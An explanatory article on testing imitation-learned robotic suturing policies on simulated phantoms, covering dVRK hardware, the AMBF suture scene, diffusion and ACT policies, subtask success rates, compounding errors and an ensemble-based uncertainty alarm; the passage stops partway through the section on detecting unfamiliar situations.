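# Testing learned robotic suturing on simulated phantoms: camera changes, tissue movement and the gap to clinical use

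## Learned suturing and the reasons for testing it in simulation

Robotic suturing means joining tissue with a needle and thread held by a robot's instruments. In hospitals, a surgeon steers those instruments by hand from a console. Several research groups want to give part of that work to a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and robot positions into robot movements. They mostly use imitation learning, in which people perform the task on the robot many times and training adjusts the program until it reproduces the recorded actions. They test the policy on a phantom, an artificial stand-in for tissue (a suture pad, for example), or on a simulated phantom that exists only in software.

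In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for automating suturing: nearly every operation involves it, the work is slow and repetitive, and trained surgeons are in short supply. But a stitch consists of several delicate movements, most of which can injure tissue, and nobody can tell by inspecting a learned program when it will get one wrong.

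### The robot and its cameras

Much of this research uses a version of the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's robot for keyhole surgery. Its thin instruments enter the body through small ports, next to an endoscope, the camera that shows the surgeon the inside of the body. The surgeon sits at a console with a stereo display and two hand controllers, and the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research*, a 2021 review by D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues, reports that surgeons had by then performed more than seven million procedures with over 5,000 of these machines.

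The da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) consists of retired da Vinci hardware with new controller electronics, which let researchers read and command the arms at any level of the control system. A full kit has up to three instrument arms, an endoscope arm and the console. Johns Hopkins and Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed it with Intuitive in 2012. D'Ettorre and colleagues counted 40 research centres in its community.

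For learned suturing, laboratories often add small cameras at the instruments' wrists. The endoscope may not move. In *SurgiPose* (2025), a study of policies for lifting tissue and picking up needles, it stayed still throughout each procedure. During an operation, a surgeon moves the endoscope from the console as needed, so a policy trained only with a fixed view has no experience of these routine camera movements.

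### One stitch, step by step

A surgical needle is a stiff arc, sharp at one end, with the thread attached at the other. To find out where people go wrong with it, Hutchinson, Li and colleagues reviewed videos of eight surgeons of mixed experience suturing a bench-top model with a da Vinci robot, and found errors in 345 of 750 suturing gestures (*Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, 2021). *Microvascular errors of technique* (Esanu, Marziali and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of blood vessels under 2 mm wide and describes what a bad stitch does to tissue. These findings help identify where a stitch is likely to go wrong, but they do not give the failure rate of a learned policy, because human operators made the errors and a slip does more harm in a tiny vessel than in skin.

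The robot first has to grasp the needle. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching a dVRK to take the needle near its tip with the left gripper and pass it to the right gripper, which takes it near the base. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, accepted practice is to hold the needle half to two-thirds of the way back from the tip and at right angles to the jaws. A needle that sits crooked in the jaws enters the tissue at the wrong angle, and if it falls, someone has to find it inside the patient. The surgeons in the videos dropped the needle only three times.

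In the next step, alignment, the needle tip goes to the entry point. Surgeons seldom made errors in this step (22 of 166 gestures), but the entry point determines how much tissue the stitch takes. Unequal bites on the two sides make the wound edges fold in, and uneven spacing leaves gaps between stitches.

Once the tip has pierced the surface, the instrument has to turn the needle along its own arc, because a straight push drags the shaft sideways and can tear the tissue. Of 164 such gestures, 82 contained an error, nearly always a repeated attempt or a departure from the curve. The surgeons were trying to bring the tip out at a mark while the fabric hid the tip from view. Some of the worst faults arise while the tip is hidden. A shallow stitch holds only part of the tissue's thickness, and a deep stitch in a blood vessel can catch the opposite wall and narrow or close the vessel. Of the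 articles that Esanu and colleagues reviewed, 21 describe such back-wall stitches.

To extract the needle, a gripper grasps it where it emerges from the tissue and pulls it out, with the thread following. If it pulls too hard, the thread cuts through the tissue. If the thread runs out too fast, the surgeon may have to place the stitch again, and the extra hole can bleed. Hutchinson and colleagues recorded errors in 121 of 163 of these pulls, the highest rate of any gesture, but almost all the errors occurred because something left the camera's view. This is a hazard because nobody can see what the instrument is touching, but it is not an injury in itself.

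Before another stitch, the left instrument hands the needle back to the right one. Surgeons made errors in 71 of 119 hand-overs, mostly by leaving the needle at a bad angle, so the next stitch started with a poor grasp.

The last step is tying the knot. One gripper wraps the thread around the other, which grasps the loose end, and the two pull apart. The knot must be tight enough to hold the edges together without cutting off blood flow to the tissue inside it. Of the 33 keyhole surgeons surveyed for *Integrating subjective perceptions and objective video analysis to identify challenges*, 42.4% named knot tying as the hardest part, ahead of needle handling (27.3%) and thread tension (21.2%). Tension is especially hard to control on robots without force feedback, because the surgeon has to judge it by eye. In *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon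 cognitive load*, a 2026 comparison of robotic with conventional keyhole suturing, surgeons using such robots broke an average of 0.14 threads per repeat operation, while those using conventional instruments broke none. The same study found fewer misplaced stitches with the robot in first operations. Haworth and colleagues' policies also lack force feedback, since their only inputs are images and arm positions.

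A success rate, the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion for completing the task, can miss much of this harm. Haworth and colleagues counted a needle throw as a success if the needle passed through both sides of the wound within 120 seconds. They measured separately how far each puncture lay from its target, but a throw that ripped the pad on the way through would still count as a success.

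### Planned and learned suturing

Earlier systems mostly planned their stitches. Cameras or markers measure where the needle and the wound are, and software computes a path from that geometry. Suppose a needle of radius *r* has to enter flat tissue at one point and leave it at another, a distance *d* away. For a shallow stitch the centre of its arc must then lie above the surface at a height of

*h* = √(*r*² − (*d*/2)²)

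and turning the needle about that centre carries the tip from the first point to the second. With a radius of 8 mm and points 10 mm apart, the centre sits 6.2 mm up and the needle reaches 1.8 mm deep. Real planners also have to handle soft tissue and the limits of the arm. Still, an engineer can follow the reasoning. If the tissue slides 3 mm after the measurement and nothing corrects for it, the needle will go in 3 mm off target, and nobody needs an experiment to find that out.

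The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) belongs to this family. A surgeon defines the line of the suture, and the system works out the entry points along it. Planning depends on correct measurements and settings. Empleo and colleagues write that when these are wrong, a planned system copes badly with a new needle position or suture point and usually fails. Some groups made the problem easier with modified needles or special tools, but hospitals may not be able to use them because rules restrict their equipment.

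A learned policy skips the explicit geometry. In its simplest form it is a function,

*â* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*o*)

where *o* is the observation (camera images, often with the positions of the arms), *â* is the movement that the policy outputs, and θ stands for the numbers inside a neural network. Training sets those numbers so that *â* comes close to what the demonstrator did. Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, and execute part or all of it before taking in a new image. Haworth and colleagues recorded 1,890 demonstrations for this purpose. In 454 of them the operator started from a failure, such as an early policy had produced, and showed how to recover. Such examples matter because errors compound: a small slip puts the needle where no demonstrator ever had it, the next image is unfamiliar, and the next movement may be worse.

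The code of such a policy shows an engineer how the network multiplies and adds numbers, but it is the same whether the policy sews well or badly. An engineer cannot check a particular line to see how the policy handles a slipping needle, because that response is spread over θ. Testing every input is also impossible, since a single endoscope image at the resolution used by Haworth and colleagues has more than 500,000 pixels. This is usually called the "black box" problem. It also affects planners that use a neural network to find the needle, but in that case the engineer can inspect the network's measurement before the arm moves.

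Engineers therefore pay close attention to whether a situation resembles the training data. A situation that does not is called out of distribution, such as when the camera is tilted further than in any demonstration or the needle lies where no operator ever placed it. The demonstrations then give little reason to expect the policy to succeed, although it may still do so, and many failures happen in familiar scenes. Empleo and colleagues add that many models provide no measure of confidence, or one that hardly differs between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Their system estimates its uncertainty and returns control to the surgeon when the uncertainty is high.

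### Levels of autonomy, and where robots stand in 2026

How much a failure matters depends on who is in control when it happens. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) sorts surgical robots by an existing six-level scale of autonomy and describes the first five levels.

| Level | Division of work | In suturing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement | The instruments copy the surgeon's hands |
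| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or supports the surgeon, who keeps control | The robot compensates for a beating heart while the surgeon sews |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out one task to the surgeon's specification | The surgeon sets the line or the points, and the robot sews |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot plans a task, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot updates it along the way | The robot derives the stitch points from live images |
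| 4, high autonomy | The robot plans and performs a series of tasks under supervision | Suturing is one item in the robot's plan |

Level 5 is full autonomy, for which they found no relevant example. They also distinguish automatic behaviour, which is predictable and allows only small adjustments, from autonomous behaviour, which handles large changes by replanning. A learned policy fits neither category well, because it can adapt to a moved needle without an explicit plan but is not predictable in the way automatic behaviour must be.

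Commercial surgical robots rank low on the autonomy scale. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Those three mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, gives suturing as an example of what Level 3 robots can do, but the list compiled by Lee and colleagues doesn't support this.

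People apply the scale differently, so its levels should be compared with care. Attanasio and colleagues place the da Vinci at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues, whose scale has no zero, place it at Level 1. *Surgery 4.0*, another recent review, rates bone milling at Level 4. However the scale is applied, the da Vinci does not sew by itself, and this was still true in September 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the latest model has force feedback, newly cleared in Europe, and far more computing power, but that the surgeon still controls both the camera and the instruments.

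Research systems have gone further, including one that performed gallbladder removal on ex vivo tissue (tissue removed from the body). Haworth and colleagues consider suturing to require more dexterity than gallbladder removal, and wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet shown a complete autonomous suturing procedure on physical hardware. In their own system, a person marks the entry and exit points on a screen, which corresponds to Level 2. Empleo and colleagues place their system at Level 2 to 3.

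### Safety assurance, and why simulation comes first

Safety assurance here means an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Tests can support or refute the claim "This policy drives a needle through a flat pad under a fixed endoscope, with a surgeon ready to take over" because it states a use. The claim "This policy sutures safely" does not specify the tissue, the camera or the person standing by. At Levels 2 and 3, the argument must also cover that person, because a warning is of little help if it comes after the tissue has torn.

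Developers of medical devices ordinarily argue that a device is safe by listing what can fail and reducing each risk. Attanasio and colleagues observe that the way deep learning processes information prevents such a detailed analysis, and they have some hope for methods that explain a network's outputs. Without such methods, most of the evidence has to come from running the policy many times under bad conditions, which simulation makes practical.

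Physical trials are slow. Haworth and colleagues tested each policy on ten complete suturing procedures, and after every failed task a person reset the equipment by hand before the next one. If every task in a procedure failed, the time limits would add up to seven minutes, not counting resets. A simulator resets automatically, and several copies can run overnight. Trials on live animals are much harder to run. Esanu and colleagues note that cost and ethical concerns limit even the training of surgeons on rats, although only a living vessel shows whether a bad stitch makes the blood clot.

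The second advantage of simulation is repeatability. A needle leaves holes in a physical pad, and a technician can't put it back in exactly the same place each time. In software, a researcher can restore the same starting scene and move only the camera, which makes it much easier to attribute a difference in the result to the camera. A deliberate change to the test scene is called a perturbation.

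Simulation also lets researchers cause failures on purpose. Empleo and colleagues dropped the needle, moved the camera and moved the phantom while their policy was running, and they tested whether a separate safety mechanism would stop movements that pull the needle out and tear the wound. On a physical robot, each tear ruins a pad and perhaps an instrument, and nobody could run the experiment on a patient.

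But a simulator can test only what its makers have built into it. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) models inserting, driving and extracting the needle, with the needle confined to a single plane and only its starting position varied. It leaves out re-grasping, hand-over and knot-tying. These include the step that surgeons most often called the hardest and the hand-over that went wrong in 60% of attempts on the bench, so a perfect score in that simulator would leave both untested.

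## How a simulated phantom is built and a policy trained on it

A simulated phantom needs a shape, a surface colour and rules for what happens when a needle touches it. Those rules determine which mistakes a test can reveal. Several studies of learned suturing use the rules in the Asynchronous Multi-Body Framework (AMBF), an open-source simulator. Its suturing scene became the basis of a public competition, the AccelNet Surgical Robotics Challenge. Empleo and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern Denmark, trained and tested their policy in the same scene.

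### The AMBF suturing scene

AMBF treats a scene mainly as solid pieces connected by joints. At every time step, it calculates how the pieces move from the commands to the robot's motors and any contact between pieces. Text files describe each piece, joint and camera. A researcher's program runs separately, reads positions from the simulator and sends back movement commands. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Suturing Tasks Automation Based on Skills Learned From Demonstrations*, used a message format that the dVRK also uses, so a program that drives the simulated arms can in principle drive physical ones.

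The simulated scene contains two instrument arms with da Vinci needle drivers, an endoscope arm with a stereo camera, and a needle with thread attached. The arms' dimensions come from measurements of a first-generation da Vinci. The needle has a radius of 10.18 mm and covers 120 degrees of a circle, so it is about 21 mm long along the curve. Red markers on the pad show where the needle should go in and come out.

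Zhou and colleagues scanned a commercial suture pad from 3D-Med with MRI and loaded the scanned volume into the simulator. They chose MRI over CT because it gives better contrast in soft materials, and they suggest scanning real tissue in the same way. The simulated pad therefore has the same shape as one that a laboratory can buy and use with a physical robot, but this kind of scan does not record stiffness.

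Under the competition's rules in Collaborative Robotics' *Challenge 1*, entrants had to locate the needle using a simulated endoscope that supplied stereo video at 1080p and 30 frames per second, with the needle 80 to 200 mm away. A 2026 competition in moving pegs still used AMBF. According to Surgical Robotics AI's *AMBF Simulation Setup*, the organisers matched the virtual camera to the one on their physical robot, including the 20 mm between its two lenses. This makes distances in the simulated and real images comparable, but it doesn't match their lighting or texture.

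The scene responds so slowly that Empleo and colleagues could not run a velocity controller in it faster than once per second, whereas the dVRK accepts at least 100 commands per second.

### Ready-made holes and a pad that is probably rigid

When two solid pieces overlap, a simulator of this type pushes them apart. If it applied this rule strictly, a needle would stop at the surface of the pad. The AMBF scene avoids this by using a phantom with holes in it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe phantoms with marked entry and exit holes for the needle and thread in *SurgicAI*, a training platform built on the scene. The Surgical Robotics Challenge's *Python API* page also lists the needle, the entry holes and the exit holes as objects that a program can address. To insert the curved needle, the robot steers it into one hole and out of another, so the simulator does not need to compute how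 tissue parts in front of a sharp tip.

Wu and colleagues report that the gripper can shift out of position and fail to grasp the needle if it bumps into the phantom while reaching. They use a contact sensor on the gripper that detects the needle to decide whether a grasp has worked.

In the insertion contest described in Collaborative Robotics' *Challenge 2*, entrants had to get the needle through a 5 mm square around each of the two points and leave at least 5 mm of the tip showing. The organisers ranked successful entrants by completion time, so a fast, rough insertion would beat a slow, gentle one.

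The published descriptions differ on whether the pad deforms. In an earlier version of the SurgicAI paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that the scene's soft-body dynamics made the tissue more realistic. In the final version, they instead described a deformable thread and its interaction with the phantom. The final version also describes the files that define the scene as lists of rigid bodies, joints and cameras. Empleo and colleagues imitated the movement of deforming tissue by moving the whole phantom to a new position. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the thread bends but the pad does not.

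If the phantom is simulated as a rigid pad, the scene cannot reproduce much of the harm that a bad stitch does. The pad cannot stretch when the needle drags sideways, its wound edges cannot fold in, and a thread pulled too hard will not cut through it. The scene can show that the needle missed the exit hole, that a gripper dropped it, or that it left the wound when it should have stayed in, but the damage has to be inferred from the movement.

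A simulated suturing scene can even omit the thread. The Surgical Robotics Challenge's *Getting Started* page gives a separate command for launching the scene with only a needle. Empleo and colleagues list two instrument arms, an endoscope arm, the 3D-Med phantom and a needle in their scene, but do not mention thread.

### What other simulators compute

SurgicAI uses the physics of the AMBF scene and adds policy training. It divides a stitch into five subtasks (grasping the needle, placing its tip at the entry point, inserting it, handing it over and pulling it out) and does not include knot-tying. It provides recorded demonstrations for imitation and also supports reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. With the graphics switched off, 150,000 training steps took about 28 minutes on one graphics processor.

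ORBIT-Surgical represents soft tissue more directly. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes it as an open-source framework built on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, with more than a dozen benchmark tasks and support for rigid and soft objects. It models soft objects with the finite element method, which divides a body into many small blocks. Each block resists stretching and shearing according to the material's stiffness, and the program solves for the corner positions at which the forces balance. This method works well for a pad that bulges under pressure. Piercing is harder to simulate because the needle has to pass between or through blocks that share corners, and the program needs an extra rule for separating them.

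Wu and colleagues write that ORBIT-Surgical produces realistic images and can run many copies of a scene at once, but handles only fairly simple tasks, such as reaching and placing, and struggles with multi-stage procedures like suturing. They were presenting a competing platform, so their assessment is not neutral. Still, a soft pad is of limited use for testing suturing if the simulator has no suturing task.

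SurRoL is another platform compatible with the dVRK, and its developers have transferred policies from it to a physical robot. Its first version had no soft bodies, but a later one adds them with the material point method, which represents tissue as a cloud of particles. Each particle has a mass and stores how far the material around it has stretched. At every step the program transfers the particles' mass and motion to a regular grid, computes the forces there, and passes new velocities back to the particles. The particles are not joined into fixed blocks, so material can separate more easily than in a finite element model. However, details smaller than a grid cell blur, which is a drawback for suturing because the needle is thin.

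*Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* applies this technique to suturing. It also uses position-based dynamics, which moves a set of points and then corrects them until they satisfy conditions such as a constant distance between neighbours. The corrections are quick to compute, but in the basic method the apparent stiffness depends partly on how many rounds of correction the program makes. The simulator confines the needle to a single plane, so a scene with soft tissue can still have a simpler needle than AMBF, where the needle turns freely in three dimensions.

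All these programs use equations of motion that an engineer can inspect, unlike world models, which generate video of the expected results of a robot's actions.

### Demonstrations written by a script

Empleo and colleagues trained their policy on one part of the stitch, bringing the needle tip to the entry point and driving the needle through the pad. The right gripper already holds the needle when a run begins, which they compare to a surgeon giving control to the automatic system partway through a procedure. The policy does not pick the needle up, hand it over, pull it out or tie a knot.

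The researchers wrote a program, called a scripted demonstrator, to perform the demonstrations instead of a person. It read the exact positions of the needle and the entry point from the simulator and used them to compute a perfect insertion. It produced about 100 demonstrations for training and about 33 for validation, which means checking the policy's predictions on examples not used to adjust it. The policy received only the endoscope image and the arm's joint positions, so it had to learn to infer the positions of the needle and the entry point from the image.

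A script can run indefinitely at almost no cost, but the Danish one works only in simulation because it needs the needle's exact position, which is not available on a physical robot. It also demonstrates only one style of insertion. Human operators hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves, so a policy trained on their recordings has at least some corrections to imitate. Haworth and colleagues also deliberately recorded recoveries from failure. The Danish script had no failures, so its demonstrations include no recoveries.

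The researchers varied the demonstrations by moving the pad before each one, so a policy had to find the entry point in the image and steer towards it. If the pad had always been in the same place, a policy could have scored well by memorising a single path and ignoring the image.

Each record of the instrument contains ten numbers: three for its position, six for its orientation and one for the state of its gripper. The six orientation numbers are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, a 3 × 3 table that describes how an object is turned. The third column can be calculated from the other two, so leaving it out loses no information. The policy's output has the same form.

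### How a diffusion policy learns a movement

Training a policy simply to match the demonstrator's movement fails when good demonstrations differ. Empleo and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that one demonstrator passes on the left and another on the right. The movement with the smallest average error lies between the two and runs into the obstacle.

A diffusion policy learns a range of plausible movements and picks one of them. It does this by learning to remove noise. One round of training goes as follows:

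1. The program takes a run of eight consecutive movements from a demonstration, together with the observations that go with it.
2. It picks a noise level *k*, draws random numbers of that size and adds them to the movements.
3. The network receives the noisy movements, the noise level and the observations, and estimates the noise.
4. The program compares the estimate with the noise that it really added and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

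Empleo and colleagues write the quantity to reduce, called the loss, as

𝓛 = MSE(ε<sub>k</sub>, ε<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t,0</sub> + ε<sub>k</sub>, *k*))

where *a*<sub>t,0</sub> is the clean run of movements, ε<sub>k</sub> is the added noise, ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network's estimate, and MSE stands for mean squared error. The formula leaves out the observation, although the network receives it as well.

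Suppose the demonstrator moved the needle 2.0 mm forward and the program added 1.5 mm of noise, so the network receives 3.5 mm. If the network estimates the noise at 1.3 mm, the error is 0.2 mm and the squared error is 0.04 mm². The network cannot tell from the 3.5 mm alone how much is noise, but it can use the image, which might show that the entry point is only 2 mm away. By learning to estimate noise, the network therefore learns which movements belong with which images.

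In use, there is no clean movement to begin with. The policy starts from pure random numbers and repeats one operation:

*a*<sub>k−1</sub> = α(*a*<sub>k</sub> − γ ε<sub>θ</sub>(*o*, *a*<sub>k</sub>, *k*) + 𝒩(0, σ²*I*))

Here *o* is the observation and γ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The last term adds a little fresh noise of variance σ², and α rescales the result. In the Danish study, the policy applies this step 100 times to produce a movement that fits the observation.

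One can picture a landscape in which the demonstrator's likely movements lie in valleys. Each round takes a small, slightly shaky step downhill, in the same form as ordinary gradient descent:

*x*′ = *x* − γ∇*E*(*x*)

where *E* is the height of the landscape and ∇*E* its slope, which the network has learned to estimate. With an obstacle in the way there are two valleys, one on each side. The random starting point and the added noise settle which valley the movement ends in, and it seldom comes to rest on the ridge between them. The price is computing time, since every decision needs 100 passes through the network, and Empleo and colleagues run an ensemble of several such networks side by side to measure uncertainty.

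### Four observations in, eight movements out

The Danish policy uses the last four observations to predict eight movements, then carries out the first four. After observation 20, for example, it uses observations 17 to 20 to predict movements 21 to 28 and carries out 21 to 24. It then uses the four latest observations to predict movements 25 to 32. Each movement consists of ten numbers, and the network removes the noise from all 80 numbers together.

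The policy can detect whether the needle or the pad is moving from several past observations, but not from a single image. Predicting several movements at once keeps them consistent with each other. A policy that made a new random choice at every step might start to the left of an obstacle, then switch to the right, and make no progress. Discarding the second half of the prediction limits how long the policy acts on old information. Similarly, in model predictive control, a controller plans well ahead, executes only the start of the plan and then plans again.

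Even so, the policy makes four movements at a time without using new observations. If the pad slides just after observation 20, the policy cannot adjust movements 21 to 24 in response. Executing fewer movements at a time would shorten the delay but require more decisions and more computing.

Action chunking with transformers (ACT) is the main alternative to a diffusion policy for this kind of work. A transformer is a neural network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. ACT also predicts a chunk of movements, but in a single pass rather than by repeatedly removing noise. To handle disagreement between demonstrations, a second network compresses each demonstrated chunk during training into a short code for how the demonstrator carried it out, such as passing on the left. The main network learns to reproduce the chunk from the images and this code. In use, the code stays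 at a fixed neutral value, so the same input always produces the same movement, whereas a diffusion policy can produce different movements from one run to the next.

ACT can also predict a new chunk at every step and average all its predictions for the current moment. New images then affect the movement immediately, although older predictions still count in the average. Empleo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a transformer policy learned suturing, tissue retraction and knot-tying on a surgical robot and worked despite errors in the measured position of the arms.

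SurgicAI's own policies choose one movement at a time, using only the current state. Wu and colleagues consider this inadequate for behaviour that depends on what came before, such as a pause or a correction, and name ACT and diffusion policy as the methods to try next.

### Success rates when nothing is disturbed

Measuring how a moved camera affects a policy requires knowing the policy's success rate with the camera in its original position. Empleo and colleagues do not report this rate for their insertion policy. Other simulation studies do report success rates without disturbances, but nearly always for policies with an easier task, because those policies receive the exact position of everything from the simulator.

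Zhou and colleagues asked ten people, four of them with experience of surgical training and the dVRK, to sew four stitches in each of two simulated pads. From one recorded needle path at a time, their method learned a formula that could produce similar paths elsewhere. In simplified form it is

*ÿ* = α(β(*g* − *y*) − *ẏ*) + *f*

where *y* is the position of the needle, *ẏ* its velocity, *ÿ* its acceleration and *g* the goal. The bracketed part acts like a damped spring that pulls the needle towards the goal. The term *f*, learned from the demonstration, bends the path into the right curve and fades to nothing as the movement ends. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 80 learned paths between the same markers, 76 of them (95%) completed the stitch. They put the rate at about 91.5% when the method learned from more experienced people and had to work at other markers or on the other pad. An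 ordinary script picked up the needle and positioned the arms for the hand-over.

Wu and colleagues tested longer sequences in SurgicAI. Their policies combined imitation with reinforcement learning and received the true positions of the needle, the holes and the grippers. Without demonstrations, several standard reinforcement learning methods almost never succeeded within 150,000 steps when the only reward came at the end. A combined policy placed the needle correctly in 50% of runs with ten demonstrations and in 90% with 30.

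The following criteria define success in each subtask. The last two columns give results for separate policies that took camera images and the arm's position as input and used R3M, an image network pretrained for robot manipulation.

| Subtask | Largest error allowed | Further condition | Success from images, front camera | Success from images, back camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 1 mm and 10° | The gripper's sensor detects the needle | 22% | 35% |
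| Placing | 5 mm and 10° | None | 40% | 22% |
| Inserting | 5 mm and 10° | The needle passes through both holes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hand-over | 2 mm and 15° | The gripper's sensor detects the needle | 80% | 98% |
| Pulling out | 5 mm and 20° | The needle leaves the phantom | 82% | 63% |

When given true positions, the combined policies reached at least 90% on every subtask. The drop to 22% or 35% for grasping from images suggests that much of the difficulty lies in locating the needle in the images. The drop may overstate that difficulty, because Wu and colleagues kept the image network fixed and used a simple policy that predicts one step at a time. A diffusion policy might do better on the same images.

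The tolerances are loose by surgical standards. A needle tip 5 mm from the entry point counts as correctly placed. That is twice the error the competition allowed and more than the width of the small blood vessels that Esanu and colleagues reviewed. The insertion subtask is stricter than its 5 mm tolerance suggests, because the needle must also go through both holes.

Wu and colleagues tested two designs on a whole stitch, a sequence that ends when the needle leaves the pad, with 100 runs each. A single policy trained on the entire sequence completed 15% of runs. A design with five separate policies, one for each subtask, and a sixth that selected which to run completed 52%. The claim that SurgicAI sutures successfully about half the time comes from this second result.

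The 52% success rate for the whole stitch may well come from older policies than the subtask rates in the final version of the paper. Wu and colleagues reported the same whole-stitch results in an earlier version, with lower success rates for the five subtasks, between 85% and 90%. Those rates multiply to 53%, so if the whole-stitch results belong to the older policies, independent failures at each step explain nearly all of the loss. If they belong to the newer policies, whose subtask rates multiply to about 80%, the shortfall would suggest that problems in one step carry over to the next.

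Muratore, Pescio and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Nail It!*, a simulator built on the Unity game engine. Their abstract gives 95% accuracy on the suturing task, but in their results table 95% is the full training method's success rate for reaching the needle. Its success rate is 90% for placing the needle on a target and 88% for the complete task. The complete task consists of reaching, grasping and placing the needle, and does not include inserting it.

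In a further test with two arms, a script inserted the needle. The second arm then had to grasp the exposed tip but never learned to do so reliably. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to small deviations in the needle's position after insertion, which led to configurations that training had not covered consistently. They leave soft tissue to future work.

The criterion is also less precise than SurgicAI's. A run of the complete task earns its final reward for correct placement, but the main text doesn't define correct placement in millimetres. It mentions sub-millimetre placement constraints, which seems inconsistent with the average final errors of 2.1 mm for placement and 2.9 mm for the complete task. These errors are still small compared with the variation in the target's position, which was up to 15 mm.

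*Nail It!* trains a policy by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The policy takes 20 numbers as input (joint positions, the tool's position relative to the target, and contact) rather than images. Muratore and colleagues rewarded partial progress, made the task harder in stages, and varied the positions and shapes of objects during training. The last two measures together raised success on the complete task from 78% to 88%. Training ran for millions of steps, whereas Wu and colleagues stopped at 150,000, so their near-zero results for pure reinforcement learning may partly reflect a short training run.

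### How small errors compound

One slip makes the next more likely, because it takes the policy away from its demonstrations, and a simple calculation shows how quickly the damage can grow with the length of a task. Suppose that at each step a policy has a probability ε of straying from the situations in its demonstrations, and that it never finds its way back. If it strays at the first of *T* steps, all *T* go wrong, if it strays at the second, *T* − 1 do, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

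ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length of the task. A policy that recovered immediately would have only ε*T* bad steps.

In SurgicAI, the combined policies needed roughly 80 to 110 steps for each subtask, or about 480 for all five. With ε at one in 10,000, the formula gives about 0.5 bad steps for a subtask of 95 steps and 11.5 for the whole stitch, so a task about five times as long has about 25 times as many bad steps. Real policies recover from some mistakes, and training can help them recover from more.

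Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result of their single policy to accumulated errors, which led it into states that differed substantially from the demonstrations. Their figures fit this explanation. The single policy completed grasping and placing in 64% of runs, and after that only about 60% of the remaining runs completed each further subtask. The set of five policies kept between 82% and 87% at the same stages. But one network that has to learn five different movements may perform each of them less well, and the comparison does not separate that effect from accumulated errors.

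To address this, they trained each subtask from imperfect starting positions. For example, a grasp counts as successful if it is off by no more than 1 mm and 10 degrees, but the placing policy was trained on grasps off by up to 1.5 mm and 12 degrees, so its training covered larger errors than a successful grasp can have. The hand-over lacks this margin, because a successful hand-over may be off by 2 mm and the policy that pulls the needle out was trained only on grasps within 1.5 mm. A run can therefore pass the hand-over test and begin the next subtask outside the range covered in training.

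Action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions the policy makes. At four movements per decision, a stitch of 480 movements takes 120 decisions, so the policy has fewer chances to stray. The benefit shrinks if longer predictions are wrong more often. The policy also can't react to a bad chunk until all four movements have run.

The spring formula that Zhou and colleagues used avoids this drift because it keeps pulling the needle towards the goal, whatever happens along the path. Small errors therefore shrink, as long as the program has the correct position for the goal. A network trained on images has no such built-in pull and corrects an error only if it learned the correction from its training data.

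The Danish demonstrations help somewhat here while the needle is still in the air. A needle 3 mm to the left of its path looks much like a needle on the correct path to a pad 3 mm further right, and the training data include pads in many places. This no longer works once the tip is inside the pad, because the needle is then in contact with the hole and every demonstration follows a perfect arc from that point on. The policy therefore has no example of correcting an insertion that began badly.

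## Detecting unfamiliar situations and limiting the needle's motion

A policy with no example of how to correct a bad insertion needs external safeguards, and Empleo and colleagues provide two. Before each movement, an alarm compares the predictions of several policies and should return control to the surgeon if they differ too much. A barrier then adjusts the velocity command so that a bad prediction can't carry the needle out of a chosen region. The alarm depends mostly on the camera image and the barrier on the instrument's position, so one may still work when the other fails.

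### Measuring disagreement between policies

The alarm uses an ensemble, a set of policies trained separately on the same demonstrations. Each network starts training from different random numbers and ends up with different values of θ. The networks predict nearly the same movement in familiar scenes, where the demonstrations largely determine the right one, but their predictions tend to spread out in unfamiliar scenes, where training did not make them agree. The spread is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. More data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, such as measurement noise.

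Empleo and colleagues show an ensemble of four diffusion policies at work. Each policy predicts its own sequence of eight movements, and the robot follows the average. For each timestep, the program also computes a covariance matrix Σ, a table showing how much each of the ten numbers in a movement varies between policies and how each pair varies together. The uncertainty is the largest entry in the table, ignoring minus signs:

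σ̂ = max |Σ|

The covariance of two numbers can't exceed the larger of their variances, so the largest entry is always equal to a variance. The measure therefore depends only on the number that varies most across the policies.

Suppose the four policies predict forward movements of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 mm. The average is 2.0 mm and the variance is 0.005 mm². If they predict 1, 2, 2 and 3 mm, the average is the same but the variance is 0.5 mm². A spread ten times as wide makes the variance a hundred times as large, which helps to separate strong disagreement from weak. But the ten numbers also include orientation and the state of the gripper, which are not measured in millimetres. Which number dominates depends on how the program scales them, and Empleo and colleagues do not describe the scaling.

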